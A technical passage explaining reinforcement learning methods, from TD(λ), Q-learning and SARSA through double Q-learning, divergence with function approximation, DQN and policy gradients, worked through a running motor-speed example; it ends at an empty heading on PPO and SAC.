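When the value estimates are poor, bias matters far more than noise, so a high λ helps. Once the estimates are nearly right, little bias remains, and a low λ makes the updates less noisy. The best λ therefore depends on the problem and on how far learning has progressed. In experiments on a 19-state random walk, intermediate values of λ gave the smallest errors.

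A program can use TD(λ) without waiting for later rewards by keeping a number for each state, called an eligibility trace. The trace goes up by 1 when the agent visits the state and is multiplied by γλ at every step. Each new TD error changes every state's estimate in proportion to its trace. In the three-step run above, with λ = 0.5, the second TD error of 1.9 would still raise V(Warm) by 0.95, but it would also raise V(Cool) by 0.5 × 0.45 × 1.9, or about 0.43, because the motor had been Cool one step earlier. When the step size is small, these updates closely match averaging the n-step returns.

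### Learning from a fixed batch

The two methods can converge to different estimates even when they process the same data repeatedly. Sutton and Barto give an example with two states, A and B, no discounting, and eight episodes. One episode starts in A, moves to B with a reward of 0, and ends with another reward of 0. The other seven start in B and end after one step, six with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.

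Both methods give B the value 0.75, since six of its eight visits led to a reward of 1. For A, Monte Carlo gives 0, because the only return observed from A was 0. TD gives 0.75, because A led to B with no reward, and B is worth 0.75.

*Batch TD(0) as Dynamic Programming on the Empirical MRP*, a blog post, explains why TD gives this answer. Batch TD(0) adds up the updates over the whole batch, applies the total, and repeats with a small step size. The estimates stop changing when the TD errors for each state add up to zero. Each state's value then equals the average observed reward plus γ times the average value of the observed next states. This is the Bellman equation with observed frequencies in place of p and average rewards in place of r, so batch TD(0) gives the same values as estimating the model by counting and then running dynamic programming on it.

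The same thing happens with the three motor steps above. A Cool motor turned Warm once and stayed Cool once, and a Warm motor cooled down the only time it ran. Dynamic programming on a model with these frequencies gives values of about 16.9 for Cool and 16.2 for Warm, and repeated TD updates on the three steps converge to the same values. A single pass of TD updates gave only 1.95 and 0.95. Repeated updates use the data more fully, but they reproduce the error in the estimated model, in which a Warm motor always cools down.

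The Monte Carlo estimate for A fits the eight episodes better because it matches the one return from A exactly. The TD estimate should predict new episodes better if the Markov assumption holds. What happens after B then does not depend on how the process got there, so all eight visits to B are evidence about A. But if passing through A makes the reward from B always 0, the correct value for A is 0, and the state description is missing a variable that records whether the process passed through A. One episode through A is not enough to tell which case holds.

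Batch TD(0) needs no table of transition probabilities, but it has to store the observed transitions to reuse them. Ordinary TD(0) uses each transition once and discards it. Its estimates move towards those of batch TD(0) but generally do not reach them with limited data.

*Sample-based MDP solutions* describes batch TD(0) as dynamic programming on the estimated model. If the policy is random, batch TD(0) also weights the policy's actions by how often they occurred in the batch, rather than by their true probabilities. Suppose a policy runs a Warm motor Fast with probability 10%, but did so in 4 of the 20 logged steps from Warm. Batch TD(0) then evaluates a policy that runs a Warm motor Fast 20% of the time, even though the engineer who wrote the policy knows the probability is 10%.

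*Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) proposes PSEC-TD(0), a correction that weights each update by the action's true probability divided by its observed frequency. Here, each Fast step would get a weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and each Slow step 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. On three test tasks, PSEC-TD(0) produced estimates with lower mean squared error than TD(0). It corrects only for chance in the actions, because correcting for chance in the next states would require p.

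### The double-sampling problem

TD(0) treats its target as a fixed number, although the target contains V(s′), which is also an estimate. This causes no trouble when each state has its own table entry. If a neural network or other function with parameters shared across states replaces the table, a change to V(s) can also change V(s′), and TD(0) may not converge. An alternative is to define an error measure that is zero only at the correct values and reduce it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the error.

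The natural candidate is the squared Bellman error. For each state, take the difference between the full backup and the current value, square it, and average over states. For one state this is

( E[r + γV(s′)] − V(s) )²

The average is inside the square. An agent that sees only one next state cannot compute the average, so it might square the TD error from its single sample instead. But the average of a square is larger than the square of an average whenever there is any randomness:

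E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ)

At the motor's true values, the Bellman error for running Fast in the Cool state is zero. But the TD error is +0.45 if the motor stays Cool and −0.45 if it turns Warm, so the squared single-sample loss is 0.2025 either way.

The excess of 0.2025 matters because it is a variance that depends on the values. A constant excess would not change which values gave the lowest loss. If Cool and Warm had the same value, the next state would make no difference to the TD target and the variance would be zero, so minimizing the single-sample loss pulls the two values together. When both states are weighted equally, since the motor visits them equally often in the long run, the minimum is at about 15.28 for Cool and 14.72 for Warm. The loss there is 0.112, compared with 0.2025 at the true values. More data would not correct this, because the wrong values minimize the average single-sample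 loss.

Sampling two independent next states from the same starting state solves the problem. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the TD errors for the two samples, their product averages to (E[δ])². At the motor's true values, the product is +0.2025 half the time and −0.2025 the other half, so it averages to zero. Gradient descent also needs two samples, because the gradient multiplies the average TD error by another average over next states, and using one sample for both makes the two factors depend on each other. TD(0) can work with one sample because its update contains only one such average.

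A machine that only moves forward in time cannot supply the second sample. Once the Cool motor has run Fast and turned Warm, the learner cannot go back and sample another outcome. With only three states, it could wait until the motor was Cool again, but a state that includes exact temperatures and currents may never recur. A generative model can return two next states, and a local simulator can go back to the earlier state and sample again. In a deterministic environment, one sample is enough because a second would be identical.

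## Learning which action is best: Q-learning and SARSA

The methods so far estimate the values of a given policy. Finding a good policy also requires comparing actions. Q-learning and SARSA learn to compare them from samples, without estimating p or r.

### Why control needs action values

An agent that knows only V* still needs p and r to choose an action. For example, if the motor's switch were wired backwards, so that the setting marked Slow ran the motor Fast and vice versa, V* would still be 15.5 for Cool and 14.5 for Warm, but the best setting in each state would be the opposite one.

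The action values show which speed to choose:

| State | Q*(s, Slow) | Q*(s, Fast) |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | 14.95 | 15.5 |
| Warm | 14.5 | −10 |

The largest entry in each row gives the best action, and the gap between the entries is the value lost by taking the other action for one step and then acting optimally. This loss is only 0.55 for running a Cool motor Slow, but 24.5 for running a Warm motor Fast. Watkins and Dayan (1992) add in *Q-Learning* that Q* is unique even when several policies are optimal, so a learner always has a single target.

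Action values are also easier to learn from samples. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, point out that the maximum is outside the average over next states in the optimality equation for V*, but inside it in the equation for Q*. Suppose one action always leads to a total of 10 and another leads to 0 or 18 with equal probability, which averages 9, so the state is worth 10. An agent that samples both actions and keeps the larger result gets 10 half the time and 18 the other half. Its estimate therefore approaches 14, however many samples it averages. It would also have to try both actions from the same state. An entry of Q concerns only one action, so a single observed next state gives an unbiased sample of its full backup.

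### The two updates

The optimality equation for action values can be written as an average over the next state:

Q*(s,a) = E[ r + γ max_a′ Q*(s′,a′) ]

As with TD(0), the method of Robbins and Monro turns this into an update. The agent takes action a in state s, observes r and s′, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the sampled right-hand side:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

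This is Q-learning. Each step changes only the entry for the state and action just tried.

SARSA starts from the Bellman equation for a fixed policy π instead. The average is now over the next action as well, which π chooses:

Q^π(s,a) = E[ r + γ Q^π(s′,a′) ]

The agent therefore waits until it has chosen its next action a′, and then uses the estimate for that action in place of the maximum:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

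SARSA is named after the five items in its update, s, a, r, s′ and a′. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) credits the rule to work by Rummery in 1994. If the policy π stayed fixed, SARSA would be TD(0) applied to action values. In practice, the agent usually takes the action with the highest current estimate and sometimes takes a random action, so π changes as the estimates do. This resembles policy iteration, except that the agent improves the policy without waiting for the evaluation to finish.

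Suppose all four of the motor's estimates start at zero and α = 0.5. The motor starts Cool, runs Fast and turns Warm, then runs Fast again and breaks.

| State, action, reward, next state | Q-learning target | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cool, Fast, 2, Warm | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 | Q(Cool, Fast) = 1 |
| Warm, Fast, −10, Broken | −10 | Q(Warm, Fast) = −5 |

SARSA makes the same two updates. One motor is broken and the estimates are still far from 15.5 and 14.5, but the highest entry in each row is now for the right action.

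The methods can differ on the next step. Suppose a replacement motor runs Fast and turns Warm. The Q-learning target is 2 + 0.9 × max(0, −5) = 2, so Q(Cool, Fast) rises to 1.5. SARSA gives the same result if the Warm motor runs Slow next. If it runs Fast, the SARSA target is 2 + 0.9 × (−5) = −2.5, and Q(Cool, Fast) falls to −0.75. The danger of running a Warm motor Fast lowers SARSA's estimate for the Cool state whenever the agent takes that action next. It doesn't affect the Q-learning estimate, because the Q-learning target uses the higher value of running Slow.

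### When Q-learning converges

Watkins and Dayan proved that the Q-learning estimates converge to Q* with probability 1 under the following conditions:

- the states and actions are finite in number, and the estimates are in a table with a separate entry for each pair;
- rewards are bounded and γ is below 1;
- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often;
- for each pair, the step sizes satisfy Σα = ∞ and Σα² < ∞, counting only the steps on which the agent tries that pair.

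Their proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one observed transition, with the latest on top, and a bottom card holds the initial estimates. To play action a in state s, a player searches down the deck for a card with that state and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α, the step size for that transition. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the card's next state, and continues with only the older cards. On tails, the player keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial estimate and stops.

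The Q-learning table always contains the exact optimal values of this game. After the two updates above, for example, playing Fast in the Warm state yields −10 on heads and 0 on tails, an average of −5. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real environment, so its optimal values approach Q*. In this sense the table reflects a model that the algorithm never stores. Watkins and Dayan note that a learner that stores its transitions and reuses them endlessly converges to the optimal values for the observed frequencies, much as batch TD(0) does for a fixed policy.

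Jaakkola and colleagues gave a simpler proof. By the contraction argument for value iteration, the average Q-learning target is off by at most γ times the largest error in the table, and the shrinking steps average out the noise around it. Tsitsiklis developed a similar proof at about the same time in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (1994). His proof allows the agent to choose actions based on past experience, as it does when it uses its own estimates. He says the 1992 proof implicitly ruled this out. His proof also allows unbounded rewards with finite variance.

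An agent can act well with imperfect estimates. Belomestny and colleagues show that if every entry is within ε of Q*, the policy that picks the action with the highest entry in each state has action values within 2γε/(1−γ) of Q*. For the motor and ε = 0.1, this bound is 1.8. The actual loss is zero, because errors of at most 0.1 cannot reverse the order of two entries that differ by 0.55.

The requirement to try every action in every state infinitely often is demanding. For the motor, it means running Fast in the Warm state infinitely many times and breaking a motor each time. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that the condition may seem strong, but argue that when outcomes are random, no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate can easily violate this requirement. If a Cool motor first runs Slow, Q(Cool,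 Slow) becomes 0.5 while Q(Cool, Fast) is still zero, so the agent never tries Fast there and its estimate of Cool's value settles at 10 instead of 15.5.

Even so, Singh and colleagues list several successful agents that always took the highest-rated action. These include Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, then the best in the world, and systems for controlling elevators and scheduling space shuttle work. In backgammon, the dice already lead to many different positions. The theorem's condition is sufficient, so an agent that violates it may still learn a good policy.

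Convergence also does not guarantee good rewards during learning. Suppose an agent chose the motor's speed by tossing a coin and got a new motor after each breakage. It would meet the condition, and with suitable step sizes its table would converge to Q*. But the coin-tossing policy would be worth only about 0.7 from the Cool state, however accurate the table became. The theorem does not give a time by which the estimates will be accurate, and it applies only to tables. Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations, and this problem returns with neural networks.

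### On-policy and off-policy learning

In off-policy learning, the agent follows one policy while estimating the values of another. The policy it follows is the behavior policy, and the one whose values it estimates is the target policy. In Q-learning, the target policy takes the highest-rated action in every state, whatever the agent does. The coin-tossing agent can therefore learn the optimal values without following the optimal policy. SARSA is on-policy because it estimates the values of the policy it follows, including any random actions.

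Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difference with an experiment called cliff walking. An agent moves one cell at a time on a grid, from a start in one bottom corner to a goal in the other. A cliff runs along the bottom edge between them. Each move gives a reward of −1, but stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted. Both learners take the move with the highest estimated value 90% of the time and a random move the other 10%.

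Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, which runs right along the edge. SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. During the experiment, Q-learning collects less reward per episode because its random moves sometimes take it over the edge. A random move goes in one of four directions, so each step beside the cliff has a 2.5% chance of a fall. A move otherwise earns a reward of −1, and the risk of falling lowers its expected reward by at least 2.5. The detour is therefore worthwhile for an agent that keeps moving at random, but the route along the edge is better once the random moves stop. If both learners gradually reduce their random moves to zero, both end up on the shortest route.

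The same effect occurs with the motor. Suppose the agent takes the lower-rated speed on one step in ten, in both states. A Warm motor then has a 10% chance of breaking at every step, so the Warm state is worth avoiding. Solving the Bellman equations for this behavior gives the following values.

| Method | Speed it prefers when Cool | Value from Cool while exploring | Value from Cool once exploration stops |
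|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Fast | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| SARSA | Slow | 9.6 | 10 |

The last column assumes that the agent keeps its preferred speeds and stops learning. If the agent keeps learning while exploring less, SARSA's preference also changes. When the agent chooses the lower-rated speed on one step in twenty, Fast is already slightly better for a Cool motor, at 10.98 against 10.88.

Singh and colleagues likewise note that a robot learning on-policy in a dangerous environment will tend to avoid places where exploring is risky. In their three-state problem, the best action from one state is worth 75.8 and the alternative 74.9. When the agent explores half the time, the alternative becomes the better action, worth 58.8 against 58.6. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on whether the random actions will continue after training. However, SARSA learns to avoid the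 cliff only after falling off it, and it would have to break motors to learn that a Warm motor is dangerous.

Because SARSA's estimates depend on its behavior, it needs one more condition than Q-learning to reach Q*. Singh and colleagues prove that it converges to Q* if, besides trying every action infinitely often, the agent becomes greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability of taking anything but the highest-rated action falls to zero. The proof treats the SARSA target as the Q-learning target plus a correction,

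γ [ Q(s′,a′) − max_b Q(s′,b) ]

which is zero whenever the next action is the highest-rated one. As exploration fades, the average correction vanishes and SARSA behaves like Q-learning.

Exploration has to decrease slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. One way to do this is to take a random action with probability c/n on the nth visit to a state, for some c between 0 and 1. These probabilities shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite. Learning is impractically slow under this schedule, because with c = 0.5 the agent takes only about seven random actions in the first million visits to a state. If exploration continues at a constant rate instead, as in the motor table, Singh and colleagues show that SARSA still converges, but to values that are optimal only given the forced exploration.

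Off-policy learning is more flexible because the data can come from a random policy, an earlier version of the agent or a human operator, provided the data cover the relevant actions. Q-learning works without information about which policy produced the data, since each update concerns one action and its observed outcome.

### Why the maximum is biased upward

The maximum in the Q-learning target causes a different problem when the estimates are noisy, because the largest estimate is too high on average. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0, and the estimate of each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is +1 in three of the four possible cases and −1 in the other, so it averages 0.5. With ten such actions, the largest estimate averages about 0.998, because at least one of them is almost always +1.

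The average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages, so taking the highest noisy estimate tends to overstate the best value. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's worth. The bias is small when one action is clearly best, as with a Warm motor, where modest noise will not make Fast look better than Slow. But the two values differ by only 0.55 for a Cool motor, so noise can easily reverse their order.

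Bootstrapping then spreads the error. An overestimate for one state enters the targets for the states before it, and in a loop it can feed back into its own target. If every maximum kept overstating the value of the next state by 0.5, an estimate that depended on itself would settle at an error of e = 0.9 × (0.5 + e), so e = 4.5. SARSA has much the same problem when it usually takes the highest-rated action, because it uses the same estimates to choose that action and to evaluate it.

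In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt measured the bias in simulated roulette. The player could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all with an expected loss of about 5 cents, or walk away for a reward of $0. Every bet led back to the same choice, and γ was 0.95. Since the best plan is to walk away, a typical bet has a true value of about −$0.05. After 100,000 rounds that each updated every action once, Q-learning with a step size of 1/n valued every bet at more than $22.

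The step sizes caused part of the overestimate. As with TD(0), steps of 1/n correct early errors very slowly, and here more than half of an early error remains after 100,000 rounds. With larger steps of 1/n^0.8, the estimates fell to about $9.60, still far too high. Random transitions can also make the estimates noisy, so the effect can occur without random rewards.

### Double Q-learning

The bias arises because the same noisy numbers determine both which action looks best and how much that action seems to be worth. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning separates the two steps by keeping two tables, Q_A and Q_B, and updating one of them at random after each transition. To update Q_A, the agent finds the action a* with the highest Q_A value in the next state, but takes its value from Q_B:

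Q_A(s,a) ← Q_A(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q_B(s′,a*) − Q_A(s,a) ]

The update for Q_B swaps the roles of the tables. In the example with two worthless actions, the first table still selects whichever action has the higher estimate by chance, but the second table's estimate of that action is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it averages to the correct value of 0.

The correction can go too far when the actions differ in value. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and the other 0, again with noise of +1 or −1 in each estimate. The ordinary maximum averages 0.875. With two tables, the worse action has the higher estimate in the first table a quarter of the time, so the second table's estimate of the chosen action averages ¾ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0 = 0.375. The true maximum is 0.5, so double Q-learning is too low by 0.125, a smaller error than ordinary Q-learning's overestimate of 0.375. Van Hasselt proves that this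 method never overestimates the maximum on average if the two sets of estimates are independent and unbiased.

Double Q-learning needs twice the memory of Q-learning, but each step still updates only one entry. The agent can choose actions using the average of the two tables, so it uses all its experience. Van Hasselt also proves that both tables converge to Q* under conditions similar to those for Q-learning, provided each receives infinitely many updates. In the roulette game, double Q-learning came close to the true values much sooner than Q-learning did and did not significantly underestimate them.

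His second experiment used a small grid in which each move gave a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, and reaching the goal ended the episode with a reward of 5. Moves lose 1 on average, so the best policy is to go straight to the goal. Double Q-learning collected much more reward than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was not much closer than Q-learning's to the true value of 0.36. It collected more reward because it found a better policy, which depends on the order of the action values rather than their exact size.

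Ordinary Q-learning suffers more from overestimation than from underestimation. Chen and colleagues explain this by comparing Q-learning with TD learning for the optimal policy, using the same starting estimates and samples. Q-learning takes a maximum where TD uses the value of one particular action, so its estimates never fall below TD's. TD is accurate, and Q-learning's underestimation is no worse than TD's. No similar comparison limits Q-learning's overestimation, and the bound they prove for overestimation is larger by a factor of about 1/√(1−γ), or roughly three when γ = 0.9. This gap is one reason plain Q-learning needs more data than the best model-based methods.

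## Learning with neural networks: deep Q-learning and policy gradients

Neural networks let an agent learn from camera images and joint angles, which have far too many possible values for a table. But Q-learning with a neural network is no longer guaranteed to converge. Policy-gradient methods use a network to represent the policy itself, and a short derivation shows why these methods can improve the policy without knowing p.

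### From a table to a function

A robot arm with seven joints has 10²⁸ states if the angle and speed of every joint are each divided into 100 levels. Images have far more possible states. With 256 brightness levels, the number of possible greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels has about 17,000 digits. Even if a table of that size fit in memory, nearly every entry the agent looked up would still hold its starting value, because a camera almost never produces the same image twice.

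A neural network computes an estimate from the state instead of looking it up. In the simplest form that Ye describes, it takes several weighted sums of the inputs, passes each through a fixed nonlinear function, and adds up the results with further weights. Let w stand for all the weights and Q(s,a;w) for the resulting estimate. Q-learning then becomes

w ← w + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′;w) − Q(s,a;w) ] ∇Q(s,a;w)

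The gradient ∇Q(s,a;w) lists how much the estimate changes per unit of change in each weight. As in TD(0), the update treats the target as a fixed number. A table is the special case with one weight per entry, so the gradient is 1 for the entry being updated and 0 for the others.

With shared weights, one update changes many estimates. Suppose a motor's state is its temperature T in degrees, and the estimate for running Fast is w₁ + w₂ × T/100. If the motor breaks while running Fast at 90 degrees, with a TD error of −10 and α = 0.1, the update lowers the estimate by 1.81 at 90 degrees and by almost as much at 89, where the agent may never have tried Fast. This generalization is the benefit of using a function instead of a table. But the update also lowers the estimate at 20 degrees by 1.18, although running Fast may be safe there. A network with many weights can learn to treat 20 and 90 degrees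 differently, but it needs data from both.

Continuous actions cause a separate difficulty. A game controller has a few buttons, so a program can compute Q for each and choose the action with the highest value. A joint's torque can take any value in a range, so the agent would have to solve an optimization problem at every step to find the seven torques that maximize Q.

### How the estimates can diverge

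TD learning can diverge with only two states and a single weight, w. The first state, Low, has the estimated value w and always leads to the second state, High, which has the estimated value 2w and always leads to itself. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero, and w = 0 represents them exactly.

Suppose w starts at 10, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and the learner updates only Low.

| Update | V(Low) | V(High) | TD target | TD error | New w |
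|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 21.6 | 19.44 | 8.64 | 11.66 |
| 3 | 11.66 | 23.33 | 21.00 | 9.33 | 12.60 |

Each update raises V(Low) towards its target but raises the target by more, because V(High) rises twice as fast as V(Low). The weight grows by 8% per update and reaches about 22,000 after 100 updates. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

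Each update to High shrinks w by 4%, because its TD error is 0.9 × 2w − 2w = −0.2w and its gradient is 2. The estimates therefore diverge if more than a third of the updates are for Low. An agent that learned from its own path would visit Low once and then stay in High, so w would shrink to zero. Divergence requires data in which Low is more common than it is under the policy being evaluated. With γ = 0.99, the estimates diverge if more than about 4% of the updates are for Low. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through this case with 99% of the data from Low, and finds that w moves away from zero by about 0.97αw per update.

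The cause is the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which Sutton and Barto named the "deadly triad". Removing any one of the three fixes the example. With a table, V(High) would shrink towards zero by itself and V(Low) would follow. With Monte Carlo targets, every target would be zero because every return would be zero. With on-policy data, updates from High would dominate. Q-learning with a neural network combines all three.

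The best-known example, which predates the name, is a problem Leemon Baird constructed in 1995. Five outer states all lead to one inner state, and Baird trained on all six equally often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how the weights of Q-learning then grow without bound, and contrasts this with Tesauro's backgammon program, which also bootstrapped from a function approximator but learned from its own games. With neural networks, two of the three ingredients can be unsafe together, although the survey says that any two are safe. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) splits the condition for stability into an off-policy part and a part due to nonlinearity, and either can fail without the other. *Learning to Play* (2026) also mentions a case of divergence with on-policy data.

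It is less clear how often divergence happens outside constructed examples. Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023), in *TD Convergence*, say that it is rare in practice, even with complicated networks. The lecture note cites contrary evidence from 2021 experiments, in which learning from logged data with neural networks diverged. Both can be right, because an agent that keeps acting on its own estimates will often try an action it overrates and observe the poor result, but a fixed log can't supply that correction.

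### Replay and target networks

The deep Q-network (DQN) made Q-learning with neural networks practical. DeepMind researchers introduced it in 2013, and in 2015 they applied it to 49 Atari games with the same network design and settings. DQN learned from the screen images and the score. It differs from the update above in two main ways.

The first is experience replay, in which the program stores recent transitions in a buffer and trains on random batches from it. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so training on them in order would fit the network to whatever part of the game the agent was in. Replay mixes them and lets the program use each transition many times. However, it makes the data more off-policy, because earlier versions of the agent produced much of it.

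The second is a target network, a copy of the network with frozen weights w⁻. The program computes its targets from the copy,

y = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′;w⁻)

and replaces w⁻ with the current weights only once every several thousand updates. Between replacements the targets stand still, and fitting a network to fixed targets is an ordinary regression problem.

In the two-state example, the estimates can still diverge with a target network. If w⁻ = 10 and the data come only from Low, training moves w to the target of 18. The program then copies 18 into w⁻, so the next target is 32.4, and the one after that is 58.3. Each round multiplies the weight by 2γ, as Asadi and colleagues found. When the data come from both states, the estimates diverge if more than a third of the data come from Low, just as they did without a target network. Random replay doesn't help if the buffer contains the same mixture.

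Convergence proofs need further assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 proof that DQN with replay converges to the true Q, with an error that halves when the replay buffer is four times as large. The proof mainly assumes that some setting of the network's weights represents the true Q exactly. That assumption can't be sufficient by itself, because it also holds in the two-state example, where w = 0 gives the true Q.

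### Newer results on stability

Recent work by Gallici and colleagues changes the network so that its estimates cannot grow so easily. They penalize large weights and use layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size for each input. They prove that TD learning with this combination converges, even with off-policy data and no target network or replay buffer. The two-state example gives some intuition for this result. Low has an input of 1 and High an input of 2, and rescaling both to 1 would turn Low's TD error into 0.9w − w = −0.1w, so w would shrink. Their method, PQN, also converged on Baird's problem, where the same method without normalization failed, and it trained up to 50 times faster than DQN. But the proof does not guarantee accurate values, because TD learning can converge to values far from the true Q.

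Another approach restricts how the agent collects data. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) study Q-learning with estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features. The agent acts at random with a small probability and otherwise favors actions with higher estimates, while a scaling rule stops these preferences from sharpening as the weights grow. In the two-state example, by contrast, the data stay the same however large the estimates become. Liu, Xie and Zhang prove that under their policy the weights approach a bounded region at a known rate, without any change to the Q-learning update. The weights may never settle within that region, whereas tabular Q-learning converges to Q* under a similar policy.

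*Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) also keeps the update unchanged, and gives conditions under which it converges for processes that look statistically the same when run backwards, such as a random walk on a network of roads. The motor is not reversible in this sense, because it never goes from broken to warm.

Gradient TD methods also change the update. They use a second set of weights to estimate the averages that made squared Bellman errors hard to minimize from single samples. In *High-probability sample complexities for policy evaluation with linear function approximation* (2023), one such method, TDC, reached an error below 0.01 on Baird's problem after 100,000 updates, while ordinary off-policy TD diverged. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that these methods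 converge even with nonlinear functions, but that nobody has proved that they reach the best available solution.

Target networks also have a more general theory. Van der Werf, Rozada and Marques (2026), in *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping*, prove that TD learning with a frozen copy of the network converges to within a fixed distance of its solution if the updates depend weakly enough on the copy. As in the two-state example, how often the copy is refreshed affects the speed of convergence but not whether this condition holds. They assume independent samples and do not claim that arbitrary networks satisfy the condition. They also report that few guarantees cover nonlinear functions, sampled data and target networks together.

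### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly. The policy π_θ(a|s) is usually a network with weights θ that outputs a probability for each action, or the mean and spread of a torque. The aim is to increase J(θ), the average return R(τ) over the trajectories τ that the policy produces:

J(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) R(τ)

A trajectory is a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Its probability, as Belomestny and colleagues write it, is a product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each transition:

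P_θ(τ) = P(s₀) × Π_t π_θ(a_t|s_t) p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log P_θ(τ) = log P(s₀) + Σ_t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) + Σ_t log p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)

Now differentiate with respect to θ. The starting state and the transitions depend on the environment, not on the policy's weights, so their terms have a gradient of zero:

∇ log P_θ(τ) = Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

For example, suppose a motor goes from Cool to Warm on Fast and back to Cool on Slow. If the policy runs a Cool motor Fast with probability x and a Warm motor Slow with probability y, this trajectory has probability x × ½ × y × ½. Its logarithm is log x + log y + 2 log ½. Changing the chance of warming up from ½ to 0.3 would change the constant without affecting the derivatives 1/x and 1/y.

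The remaining step is to write ∇J as an average, so that the agent can estimate it from samples. The derivative of log P is ∇P/P, so ∇P = P ∇log P. Substituting this into the gradient of J gives

∇J(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇ log P_θ(τ) = E[ R(τ) Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ]

The agent can compute everything inside the average because it observes the rewards and can differentiate its own policy. As with TD(0), the environment applies the transition function when it produces the samples, so the agent doesn't need to know it. In the basic algorithm, called REINFORCE, the agent runs the policy, multiplies the return by the gradient of the log-probabilities, and moves θ in that direction. This raises the probability of the actions in trajectories with high returns relative to those in trajectories with low returns.

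In a one-step example, a Warm motor runs once, Fast with probability x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise Slow. Fast earns −10 and Slow earns 1, so the average reward is −10x + (1 − x) = 1 − 11x. Its slope in θ is −11x(1 − x), which is −2.75 at x = ½. An agent that doesn't know these formulas can estimate the slope by multiplying each observed reward by the derivative of the log-probability of the action it took, which at x = ½ is ½ for Fast and −½ for Slow. Its samples are −10 × ½ = −5 and 1 × (−½) = −0.5, each equally likely, so they average −2.75, the same as the slope. Because the slope is negative, the agent should lower θ, which makes it run Fast less often.

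Following this gradient does not guarantee the best policy, because J can have several peaks and flat regions. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that for this reason theorists long knew little about whether policy gradients reach a global optimum. Recent proofs show that they do for particular classes of problem, using the special structure of those problems.

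### Variance, baselines and critics

Leaving out p makes the gradient estimate noisy. If the motor's designers add 100 to both rewards, the reward becomes 90 for Fast and 101 for Slow. The true gradient is still −2.75, but the samples are now 45 and −50.5. Estimating the gradient to within a standard error of 0.5 now takes about 9,100 runs, compared with about 20 before, and half of them break a motor. Longer trajectories add to the noise, because the return also includes the random outcomes of every other step.

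One remedy is to credit each action only with the rewards that follow it, since it can't affect earlier ones. Another is to subtract a baseline b from the return. This does not change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all actions must sum to 1:

E[ b ∇ log π_θ(a|s) ] = b Σ_a ∇π_θ(a|s) = b ∇1 = 0

The baseline may depend on the state but not on the action taken. For the motor with the higher rewards, the average reward is 95.5. Subtracting it leaves −5.5 for Fast and 5.5 for Slow, so both gradient samples equal −2.75 and the noise is gone. In real problems, a baseline doesn't remove all the noise, but it can still remove much of it. *OnlineCache* (2026) trains a policy to decide when a video-generating model can reuse earlier computations. The raw rewards still varied widely when the policy had almost converged, so the method subtracts each batch's average reward and divides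 by the standard deviation of the batch's rewards.

An actor-critic method learns its baseline. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that estimates the policy's state values V, usually by TD learning. The actor can then be updated without the full return, by multiplying its gradient by the TD error r + γV(s′) − V(s). If the critic is accurate, this error averages to Q(s,a) − V(s), the advantage of the action over the policy's usual behavior. With the motor's values of 15.5 and 14.5, running a Cool motor Slow gives a TD error of 1 + 0.9 × 15.5 − 15.5 = −0.55, and running a Warm motor Fast gives −24.5. These are the same gaps as in the Q* table, but each is computed from a single transition. Bootstrapping from the critic removes some of the noise of Monte Carlo returns, but it biases the gradient when the critic is inaccurate.

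### PPO and SAC

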